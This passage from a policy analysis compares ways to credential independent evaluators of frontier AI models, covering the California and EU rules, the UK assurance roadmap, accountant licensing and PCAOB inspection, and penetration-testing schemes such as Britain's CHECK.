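AB 1405 also exempts audits required by another statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, which is early enough if the effective date is when the ban on unregistered audits starts. But most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted, which would be 2027 here. If that date applies, the Illinois duty begins too late to be exempt.

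The firm would probably register anyway if the fee was low, especially if the developer wanted one audit to cover both states. The firm would then have to follow whichever state's rule was stricter on each point. For example, Illinois requires an auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, while California would bar some of the developer's recent employees from the audit team. The developer would also have to publish a redacted report for Illinois that it could otherwise have kept private.

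California registration involves no test of skill, so it would not prove an auditor's competence in Illinois. Designation as an IVO would be much better evidence. A developer worried about a fine might therefore insist on a designated IVO, although neither state requires one. If most developers did the same, California's optional designation would work almost like a licence for Illinois audits, and the number of organisations GovOps designated would affect the price of those audits. This could not happen in time for the earliest audits, because the Illinois duty starts on the same day that California's criteria are due.

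## Accreditation and qualification criteria in place of a licence

A government can try to improve evaluations without banning people who lack a credential from doing them. California will do this by designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), and American researchers, the European Union and the British government have put forward other versions. Depending on the version, a specialised body, a regulator or the customer judges whether an evaluator is good enough.

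| | Proposed programme for frontier auditors | EU Code of Practice | UK roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Audits of frontier developers, including model tests | Outside evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Independent checks of all kinds of AI |
| Who would qualify | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Individuals first |
| Who judges | A non-profit body with government backing | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Probably a professional body |
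| Position in December 2026 | A proposal | In use, with a scoring system under development | A consortium is preparing for certification |

### The argument for accreditation

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares thirteen systems for checking companies, from organic food labels to nursing home inspections, and reviews research on what makes such checks work. It concludes that the research strongly supports training, common standards and accreditation for AI auditors, but that the evidence on licences is much more mixed.

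They preferred accreditation for three reasons. Demand for AI audits would probably grow quickly, and licensing tends to reduce supply. Government agencies lacked the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems themselves. And a government could still oversee accredited auditors, so accreditation would not leave the profession to police itself.

The evidence is more encouraging for training than for licences. In one study, better-trained teams of supply chain monitors found significantly more violations. In another, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial then showed that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. Stricter licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants in several studies, and did not improve the average results of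 dentists' patients. For teachers, one study linked stricter rules to a wider spread of pupils' test scores, while others found no effect on scores.

This is better evidence for training than for accreditation, since a licence could require the same training. The studies of accountants and dentists covered changes to an existing licence, which may be a poor guide to the effect of introducing one. When American states first required midwives to have a licence, maternal deaths fell.

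The shortage of government staff is also a weaker argument against licensing than it seems. It is a reason not to have officials inspect every model, but a licensing office would only have to judge the evaluators.

The argument about supply is stronger, but it depends on accreditation staying voluntary. In six of the thirteen systems, a company chose and paid a private outside auditor, who needed official recognition before starting work. Raji and colleagues counted this as accreditation, but it restricts entry just as a licence does. Accreditation can also be as strict as a licence after the auditor starts work. The US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning, much as the FRONTIER Act would punish an IVO for missing a flaw.

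In a 2024 report on AI accountability, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, found that the supply of capable evaluators was not keeping up with the pace of AI development. It warned that credentials could restrict supply artificially if they were too strict or if too few bodies controlled them. Demand for evaluators with both the right skills and the greatest independence could exceed supply, which might raise costs in the short term. NTIA thought openness about methods might be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials.

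A credential could also reduce some costs. One group argued in comments to NTIA that government involvement in credentials could make it cheaper and safer to give auditors access to AI systems. Developers now vet each evaluator's security themselves, so an evaluator with five clients may go through five similar checks. If all five clients accepted one body's check, the evaluator would need to pass only once.

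*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) discusses a general licence for AI auditors who have completed a standard training course, but questions whether this is feasible, because AI has so many methods and applications. Someone who audits a medical device needs different knowledge from someone who looks for bias in a search engine. The paper suggests that a narrower licence might be more helpful, for example in adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can make AI systems fail.

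Frontier evaluation is much narrower than AI auditing in general, so the objection is weaker here. However, a single exam covering both biology and cyber security would exclude many people who are excellent at only one of them.

### Tiers and specialities for frontier auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed an accreditation programme with several tiers. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment, cyber security or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality-control systems.

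A virologist could therefore earn the biosecurity endorsement without learning to attack computer networks, and a developer could easily see which skills a team lacked. However, each speciality would need its own standard and examiners.

People without accreditation could take limited roles in an audit, such as technical analysis. This would let newcomers learn on the job and let teams bring in rare specialists at short notice. Brundage and colleagues also wanted to offer extra training to academics, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills. These measures should protect the supply of auditors better than requiring every team member to hold a licence.

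The proposal also adapts the usual independence rules to a small field. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the developer they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. If a long ban on developers' recent employees would exclude too many people, those employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues thought AI might need a higher limit. To stay below 15%, an organisation that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size, but there may be only five to ten developers as large as those the FRONTIER Act would require to hire an IVO.

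Brundage and colleagues proposed holding auditors accountable through an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay staff more than a government agency could. Governments would approve its standards. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and it might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which would require some auditors to have time to spare.

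The threat of revocation is weaker when a credential is voluntary. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of losing a $1 million licence was enough to deter an evaluator from skimping to save $100,000. If some clients would hire the evaluator without accreditation, the credential might be worth only $200,000, and the chance of losing it would have to be 50% to have the same effect. Voluntary accreditation needs either much more frequent inspection or clients who care strongly about whether an evaluator is accredited.

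Several co-authors work for organisations that might seek accreditation, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work better than almost anyone, but would gain if the standard kept out competitors. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for the oversight body's board to have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

The field also has little agreed practice to examine people on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has yet written criteria that are detailed enough and that everyone accepts. They suggested measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If two accredited teams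 regularly disagreed, customers would have little reason to trust the credential.

A first tier could have simpler requirements. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers who did an evaluation, what they examined, and any limits on their access or right to publish. An assessor can check these points without knowing the best way to elicit a model's abilities. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

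With accreditation alone, developers would still choose and pay their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to handle both accreditation and funding. Having someone other than the developer pay evaluators might do more for their candour than a harder exam would.

### The EU's rule for outside evaluators

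The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the potential to cause large-scale harm) to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

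According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. The requirement does not apply if the signatory has already shown that the model is about as safe as another acceptable one, or if it has failed to secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

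To qualify, evaluators need relevant academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. As under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators get this access only after a developer has hired them.

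The exception for similar models saves scarce evaluators for models that are new in some important way. It could also let through a model that small changes have made more dangerous, since the developer would have to notice the difference before bringing in outside evaluators.

If a developer can't find an evaluator, it must rely on its own tests. A shortage therefore need not delay a release, and the only available evaluator can't charge whatever it likes, whereas the first licensed IVO might be able to under the FRONTIER Act. But the public loses the outside check, and a developer that would rather avoid one has a reason not to search hard. The meaning of "reasonable efforts" may therefore matter as much as the meaning of "qualified". It could determine, for instance, whether a developer has done enough if it approaches three evaluators in the last week before a release and finds all of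 them busy.

The developer chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge whether it is qualified. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can question that choice when it checks compliance. The Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) invited experts to help develop requirements for organisations that evaluate models. The requirements would not apply to experts the Commission itself appoints to evaluate a model.

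The AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, know how to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office presented its proposal in July to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clarifications and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office said its views might change as the field develops.

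The effect on supply will depend on how the office combines the scores. If great skill could make up for limited independence, a specialist group that earns most of its income from two developers might still qualify. If evaluators had to score well on both, fewer would qualify, but developers would find it harder to hire one biased in their favour.

The office chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience in high-quality evaluations. That should make the criteria more realistic, but it also lets established evaluators help decide what newcomers must show.

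In November, the office announced another workshop, to be held in January 2027, on embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether there should be public tiers of qualification, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators. It also asks how to count work that evaluators can't discuss because of confidentiality agreements. A score based only on published reports would favour academics over people who have done years of confidential work for developers.

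Some companies or their representatives opposed the rule from the start. One submission on a draft of the Code, listed in the German Bundestag's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be voluntary because the AI Act allows either internal or external testing. It also asked the drafters to remove detailed credentials for developers' own evaluation teams, because people with varied expertise can design and run good tests. The concern about credentials is reasonable, but it does not explain why a developer should be able to avoid an outside evaluator altogether.

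The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, and it was still reviewing replies in October, as Arab 48 reported. The requests do not mean that anyone broke the law. No public count yet exists of how many signatories hired an outside evaluator because of the Code or how many used an exception, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on quality, supply or price.

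### Britain starts with individuals

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers a much wider market. "Assurance" here means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, whether it is a frontier model or a tool for sorting job applications. The government considered three ways to improve the quality of this work, according to the law firm Burges Salmon:

- certify or register individual professionals
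- certify the processes that they use
- accredit the firms that employ them

It chose to start with professional certification and left the other two as longer-term goals. It wanted to build skills and voluntary standards first, without burdening a young industry with too many rules. This order makes sense for supply, because people can start training before anyone has agreed on a complete method for auditing an AI system. An assessor needs a fairly detailed standard to accredit a firm or certify a process.

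Individual certification is less suited to frontier evaluation, which relies on teams with several kinds of expertise. It also does little to stop a firm from telling its certified staff to soften a report for a valuable client. A code of ethics might encourage staff to refuse, especially if a professional body would support them.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, said that the consortium laying the foundations of the new profession would produce a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, as steps towards certification. By June 2026, BCS was leading the work on the profession and the trade association techUK was to lead an industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, were working on better methods.

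The roadmap also promised a fund to support new approaches to assurance. About a year later, techUK's *One year on* reported that the fund was opening for applications. By then the laboratory had also set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which could eventually provide more reliable methods for certification schemes to teach and test.

Britain already has one form of accreditation in this area. UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The first group it accredited included Schellman Compliance and TUV UK, and 12 more organisations had applications under way in 2025. A certificate from one of these firms is evidence that a company manages its use of AI in an organised way, but not that anyone has tested its model for dangerous abilities such as designing a virus.

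### When a voluntary credential becomes compulsory

Accreditation may only postpone the problems of licensing. Once important customers or regulators insist on a credential, evaluators without it lose their work even though no law bans them.

Investors, insurers and buyers can demand a credential without new legislation, and this is already a realistic prospect. techUK reported that investors were asking for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers were considering it when deciding what to cover, and that buyers were starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK represents technology companies, some of which may sell assurance services, so it has an incentive to describe the market as growing.

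Brundage and colleagues suggested that governments could require audits by accredited organisations before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They also discussed a law requiring audits of all developers or systems above a threshold, but did not recommend a particular version.

Suppose that six of ten developers sell to governments that require an accredited auditor. An auditor without accreditation loses those six as clients but can still work for the other four and build up the record it needs to apply. If insurers then require those four to use accredited auditors, it loses them too. Accreditation would then affect the supply and price of audits that developers must show to someone else in much the same way as a licence.

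A regulator can create similar pressure through a voluntary code, such as the EU Code. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act until technical standards are ready, which could take three years or more. A developer can instead prove compliance in its own way, but then has to persuade the AI Office that its approach is good enough. If the office publishes scores for evaluators, most developers will probably prefer a high-scoring evaluator, even if a lower-scoring one is cheaper or better suited to the model.

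In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR noted that there is no uniform set of rules for evaluators. Choosing an evaluator with a recognised credential would be a convenient way for the companies to show that they had kept their promise, so accreditation could become standard without any official decision to require it.

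The sceptic is therefore largely right about audits and evaluations that a developer needs for a regulator, insurer or customer. But much other work would stay open. A researcher could still test a public model and publish the results, a developer could still use its own staff, and a specialist could still help an accredited team. The FRONTIER Act would also leave most of this work open. So compulsory accreditation and the act's licence would have similar effects on who can write an official report. They would differ mainly in whether a specialised body or a government official decides who qualifies.

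Customers can limit the loss of supply by accepting several credentials, or by requiring only the lead organisation to hold one. They can also allow an exception when no qualified evaluator is available, as the EU does. Before making accreditation compulsory, a government could count how many accredited teams are available in each speciality. If there were twelve teams for cyber security but only one for biology, it could require accreditation for cyber security evaluations immediately and delay the requirement for biology until more teams had qualified.

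## Accountants: education requirements and inspections

The United States has tried two ways of raising the quality of accountants' work. Between 1983 and 2015, the states required accountants to study longer before they could qualify. From 2003, a new national body inspected the finished work of firms that audit listed companies. The longer education reduced the number of new accountants without any measurable gain in quality. Inspections also led many auditors to leave the profession, but those who left were on average worse than those who stayed.

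### A fifth year of college

A certified public accountant (CPA) holds a personal licence from a state board, and only CPAs may audit the accounts of listed companies. Candidates must earn a degree, pass a four-part national exam and usually gain some work experience. The degree once required 120 semester hours of credit, or about four years of college. The "150-hour rule" added a fifth year.

The idea came from the profession itself. In 1988, 84% of voting members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) agreed to require new members to have 150 semester hours of education. The AICPA argued that accounting rules, tax law and business had all become more complex. It also feared federal regulation, because Congress had been asking why several companies failed soon after auditors approved their accounts. The members who voted had already qualified, so none of them would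 have to study for another year. Leland's theory predicts that a profession in this position will set its entry standard too high.

Florida adopted the rule in 1983, Tennessee followed in 1993, and Colorado was last in 2015. Most states let candidates spend the extra hours on almost any subject. A bill that required graduate courses failed in Oklahoma after four-year universities lobbied against it. It passed once other advanced courses also counted.

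States adopted the rule at different times, so researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) used exam records from individual universities between 1984 and 2004, controlling for national changes in each year, lasting differences between universities, and each university's own trend. The rule reduced the number of first-time exam takers by about 15%. In the year before it took effect, the number rose by 21% as candidates hurried to avoid it.

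The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant. Losing candidates who failed all four parts did little for quality, since people who fail the exam can't become CPAs anyway.

Barrios also shows why pass rates are a poor guide to quality. The average number of candidates per university who passed all four parts at each sitting fell from 3.75 before the rule to 2.87 after it. But the share of candidates who passed everything rose from 16% to 17%, because the number of failures fell by a larger proportion. A licensing office that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the rule was attracting better people.

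### Were the new accountants any better?

To measure quality after the exam, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states. He compared CPAs who were subject to the rule with CPAs of the same sex who started work in the same year but were not. Those with the extra education were promoted and became partners no sooner than the others. They stayed with their employers, and in public accounting, for about as long. Their job descriptions were no easier to read, although supporters of the rule had hoped it would improve accountants' writing.

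Résumés contain mistakes, and some accountants do not post one. But people with master's degrees were promoted faster in the same data, so the measure was precise enough to detect at least some differences in ability. A more serious problem is that a firm may promote an accountant for keeping clients happy rather than for finding errors in the clients' accounts. Barrios found that his career measures were correlated with better audits at the state level, which makes them more credible but doesn't remove the problem.

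*Occupational licensing and minority participation in professional labor markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) examined licences instead of exam entries, using the records of about 512,000 CPAs who qualified between 1986 and 2019. Their race was estimated from their names. The rule reduced the number of new CPAs by about 14% overall, close to Barrios's result. The fall was 26% for Black and Hispanic candidates and 14% for white and Asian candidates.

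Money seems to explain most of the difference. The declines were concentrated in states that offered students the least financial aid, and new CPAs increasingly came from universities whose students had well-paid parents. Sutherland and colleagues estimated that without the rule, the profession would have gained 1,390 more Black and Hispanic CPAs over ten years, when about 700 qualified each year.

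The measures of quality show no improvement, or a slight decline. Fewer people passed the exam at the first attempt and more passed at a later one. State boards disciplined CPAs with the extra education as often as those without it, for both serious and minor offences. However, only about 0.5% of CPAs ever face discipline, and boards can punish only the misconduct they discover. Newspaper job advertisements showed no sign that employers preferred candidates with the fifth year.

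The effect on price is less clear. Each entrant paid for another year of study and gave up a year's salary. A theoretical model from 1999, which Barrios cites, predicted that audit fees would rise, benefiting accountants who had qualified under the old rule. An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants who qualified under the new rule earned more. The 2021 version does not repeat this result and says that wage data were unavailable.

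Any effect on fees would also have built up slowly. Suppose accountants work for 30 years and the number of entrants each year falls by 15%. The total number of accountants would be 0.5% lower after one year, 5% lower after ten and 15% lower after 30. A new licence for AI evaluators would reduce supply faster unless it exempted people already in the field. If 15% of them failed to qualify, the number of evaluators would fall by 15% on the day the licence became mandatory.

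### States open another route

Most states no longer require the fifth year of college. By about June 2026, 40 states had created an alternative, up from about 14 a year earlier (Providence Business News, *R.I. lawmakers get closer to tackling CPA shortage*). Rhode Island and Missouri then did the same, which would bring the total to about 42. Missouri's new route opened on 28 August (Hagy, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*, 2026). The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a similar bill that month, subject to a 30-day review by Congress (Hagy, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*, 2026).

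The usual alternative is a bachelor's degree and two years of work experience. Candidates in Rhode Island must still pass the whole national exam and score at least 90 in an ethics course, as McNulty (2026) reports in *R.I. creates new CPA licensing pathway amid accountant shortage*. The states have kept the exam but let candidates replace a year of education with work experience.

The main reason was a shortage of accountants. The bill's sponsor in Rhode Island said towns were missing deadlines for their financial reports because they could not find accountants. A former head of the state's CPA society said the number of licensed CPAs there had fallen from roughly 3,000 in 2019 to about 1,000. Nationally, the number of accounting students reached a 15-year low in 2025, and about three-quarters of today's CPAs will retire within 15 years, according to figures that Providence Business News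 took from the CPA Journal. Supporters also wanted accountants to be able to work across state lines. Retirement and falling student interest also contribute to the shortage, so the fifth year cannot be the only cause.

Some evidence suggests that the change will help. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry* describes a study in which lowering the requirement from 150 hours to 120 was associated with about 25% more first-time exam candidates, with no change in their scores or pass rates. That increase is larger than the roughly 18% needed to reverse the 15% fall that Barrios measured, although the two studies cover different periods.

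### Inspecting the firms

After accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Board registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and disciplines those that break the rules, according to the SEC (2026), the federal agency that regulates share markets and supervises the Board. An unregistered firm may not audit a listed company. Registration therefore works as a light licence for the firm, whereas the CPA licence belongs to the individual.

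Inspectors examine how an audit firm trains and pays its staff, protects its independence and chooses clients, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They also review the files of individual audits, 50 to 60 a year at each of the four largest firms and perhaps 30 at smaller ones. They choose these audits by risk, looking for companies in troubled industries or with a complicated recent merger. The Board publishes findings from the inspections.

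Many small auditors decided not to work under this system. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients each left the market after the Act. They were more likely than those who stayed to have avoided the AICPA's peer reviews, in which accountants check one another's work, or to have broken the Board's rules. The leavers who were reviewed or inspected also received more serious criticism.

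This comparison is partly circular, because a firm that already plans to leave has little reason to follow the Board's rules. The evidence from the clients is more convincing. After moving to new auditors, they became more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had improved quality by encouraging bad auditors to leave.

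The threat of inspection probably mattered as much as inspection itself. Fargher, Jiang and Yu date the exits to 2002–2004 in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, but inspections began only in 2003, so some of these auditors may have left before anyone inspected them. Others may have left because of the paperwork, or because the Act placed new duties on clients that the auditors were not equipped to audit.

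### Separating inspection from the rest of the Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed several things at once. Managers had to report on their companies' internal controls, larger companies had to have those controls audited, and auditors could no longer sell many consulting services to the companies they audited. Financial reports seem to have become more reliable afterwards, but simply comparing the years before and after 2002 can't show which change was responsible.

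Foreign auditors offer a better test, because the Board must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States but some governments do not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the Board could inspect with others whom it could not, all with clients listed in the United States. Those open to inspection did better work, judging by signs such as how often they issued going-concern opinions and reported weak internal controls. The result held whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

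This comparison is not conclusive either, because countries that turn inspectors away may differ in other ways that affect audits. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries. These companies were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The Act placed no duties on them, yet their audits improved after the Board first inspected their auditor. The improvement went beyond the effect of expecting an inspection.

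Inspections reached American companies at different times, depending on their auditors and the end of their financial year. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used these differences in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* to study whether investors trusted inspected auditors' work more. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move more when it announces an unexpected profit or loss. They found that share prices did move more once the inspection system covered the company's auditor. The result measures investors' trust in the accounts, not the accounts' accuracy, but a duty that began for every company at once could not easily explain it.

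A going-concern opinion is also an imperfect sign of quality. An auditor who expects an inspector to review the file with hindsight may give more warnings to be safe, including some about companies that survive. But all three studies find an improvement, and excessive caution is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Fees and concentration

Audit fees rose sharply after the Act, but much of the increase paid for extra work. An auditor who must examine a company's internal controls as well as its accounts will charge more, even without inspections. Inspections probably raised fees too, because audit firms needed fuller records and those that stayed in the market had fewer competitors. The total rise in fees therefore overstates how much inspections added, and that amount can't be reliably calculated from the total.

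Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit nearly all of the largest American companies. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed. That loss affected large companies much more than the departure of 600 small auditors did.

Losing one large firm can raise market concentration more than losing hundreds of small ones. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Suppose five large firms each have 19% of the market and 600 small ones share the remaining 5%. The index is about 1,805. If all 600 small firms leave and the large ones divide their clients equally, it rises to 2,000. If instead one large firm collapses and the other four divide its clients equally, it rises to about 2,256.

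The loss of small auditors may still have hurt small companies badly, since those were the companies that used them. Only four large audit firms are left, so regulators have a strong reason not to close another.

### Why the results differed

| | 150-hour rule | Registration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Individuals | Firms |
| Quality | No gain found | Better on several measures |
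| Supply | About 15% fewer first-time candidates | More than 600 small auditors left |
| Price | An extra year of study for entrants; effect on fees unclear | Fees rose, partly because of the Act's other duties |

The education requirement and inspections deterred different people. A fifth year of college, like the tests for teachers, burdens strong candidates at least as much as weak ones, while inspection burdens careless auditors much more than careful ones.

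Suppose two small firms each earn $200,000 a year from listed clients. Each pays $50,000 a year for registration and record-keeping, and a bad inspection would cost either firm $1 million in fines and lost business. The careful firm has a 5% chance of a bad inspection in any year, so its expected cost is $100,000 ($50,000 plus 5% of $1 million), and it keeps its listed clients. The careless firm has a 30% chance, so its expected cost is $350,000, and it gives them up. But a careful firm that earned only $80,000 from listed clients would give them up too. Inspection selects for quality only if the cost of getting caught is large compared with the fixed cost of registration and record-keeping.

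Inspectors also looked at finished audits, which were what investors cared about. Hours of college credit were only loosely related to the quality of those audits, especially when candidates could study almost anything. The results might have been better if the states had required a year of training in detecting fraud.

Many of the worst auditors who left had avoided peer review when they could, which suggests that a voluntary scheme may miss the people who most need checking.

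The CPA licence may still be useful, since the 150-hour rule only added to its requirements and the Board inspected firms whose auditors already held it. Inspection might have worked less well if anyone could have signed an audit. The studies also used different measures, since Barrios followed careers while Lamoreaux looked at audits. Even so, the comparison suggests that a regulator with limited money should spend it on checking work before requiring longer training.

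### The Board in 2026

The Board is still operating, but its leaders are rethinking how it inspects. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, as the Board's chairman, along with three other new members. The last of the new members took office in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). The SEC's chairman promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". Logothetis knows from experience how a large audit firm works, but critics of self-regulation could reasonably worry that a former partner of one of the four largest firms is now in charge of inspecting them.

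Logothetis supported a review of the inspection programme, including more use of automation and AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The Board had also delayed a new quality-control standard for firms, and he ordered a consultation on which parts of it were unnecessary. In July the Board named 12 people to a council on modernising inspections (Bramwell 2026: *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*).

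The Board took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The inspection results it published in August 2026 for the six largest firms showed improvement, according to Cohn's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). The firms may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient or chosen easier audits. A second team of inspectors could review some of the same files to find out.

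Inspection can also help customers choose. The Board interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's auditor), and many said they used inspection reports to compare their auditor with its competitors. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Would inspection work for AI evaluators?

The Board's inspectors can compare an audit with a detailed written standard, checking, for example, whether the auditor confirmed a bank balance with the bank. AI evaluators have no such standard, so an inspector could check whether they kept full logs and did what the report describes, but often couldn't check whether their elicitation was good enough. Even in accounting, the Board was still discussing in 2026, more than twenty years after it began, whether to adopt a formal definition of audit quality.

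Accounting firms also have many clients, which gives inspectors plenty of work to sample. Suppose a careless evaluator makes a serious mistake in 30% of its evaluations. If inspectors check two evaluations, they have a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of finding nothing wrong. If they could check 55, as at a large accounting firm, the chance would be practically zero. Inspectors of AI evaluators would need to examine almost every important evaluation closely to learn as much about a firm.

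If inspectors repeated one evaluation in five at full depth, the total cost of testing would rise by about 20%. Independent assessors are scarce, and of the 90 in the middle estimate for the FRONTIER Act, 15 would have to repeat evaluations done by the other 75. A cheaper scheme could check the records of every evaluation and repeat only those that a decision to release a model had depended on.

Auditing also has enough clients to support many auditors, so it can lose bad ones. When 600 left, others could take over their clients. If inspections drove out two of the five organisations able to test a model for biological risks, some models might go without an independent test. An inspector might therefore do more good by making a weak evaluator repeat its work than by closing it.

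Mistakes in accounts often come to light later. A company may have to publish a corrected version of its earlier accounts, called a restatement, or it may go bankrupt a few months after its auditor saw no cause for concern. Inspectors use these events to decide where to look, and researchers use them to test whether inspection works. An AI evaluator's mistakes may stay hidden for much longer.

Evaluators could create something similar to a restatement by retesting old models. If developers kept earlier models available, a second team could test each one again a year later with better tools and publish any ability it found that the first team had reported as absent. Some of these discoveries would reflect progress in elicitation rather than a mistake by the first team, so the second team should also try the methods available when the first team did its tests. The results would come too late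 to stop the original release, but they would show which evaluators had missed the most.

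## Penetration testers: exams and licences for security testing

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and find weaknesses before an attacker does. The work requires many of the same skills as evaluating whether an AI model can attack a network, and a careless or dishonest person can do similar damage in either job. Britain tests the skill of penetration testers who work on its most sensitive government systems and does not restrict the rest of the market. Singapore requires nearly everyone who sells penetration tests to hold a licence, but does not test their skill.

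### How Britain's CHECK scheme works

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs CHECK, a penetration testing scheme for government departments, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Private customers may hire any tester (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*). CHECK is compulsory for government and public-sector systems that hold classified data, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). It therefore works as a licence for testing those systems and as a voluntary credential elsewhere.

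The scheme covers companies and individuals. To join, a company needs at least one qualified team leader, two recent test reports written by a proposed leader, and a certificate showing that it protects its customers' data. Membership is free, but the company must pay for the certificate and for its testers' professional titles, according to The Cyber Scheme's *CHECK Infographic 4* (2025). Every tester also needs a government security clearance.

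Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), only registered leaders and members may take part in a CHECK test. A team leader must be a permanent employee and cannot work for a second CHECK company. This makes it clear who is responsible for a test, but it also stops several small firms from sharing one expert. A similar rule for frontier evaluation could be harmful, because five organisations may each need the same expert, such as a virologist who understands language models, for a few weeks.

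The standard also governs the test itself. The company and customer first agree on the systems to test, the threats to consider and a realistic amount of time. If the customer insists on an unsuitable test, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The testers then look for all obvious weaknesses within the agreed scope, starting where the risk is greatest. They must not deliberately damage anything, and the report must list the systems in and out of scope. Clear boundaries matter for AI evaluations too, since some cyber tests of models have reached real companies' systems.

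A CHECK report must explain any sampling and any restrictions the customer imposed, details that AI evaluation reports often leave out. The testing company must reserve the right to give the NCSC a copy of each report and act on the NCSC's comments. CHECK therefore combines an entry requirement with a review of finished work. But a reviewer who only reads the report can miss a serious weakness that the testers also missed.

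### Exams and professional titles
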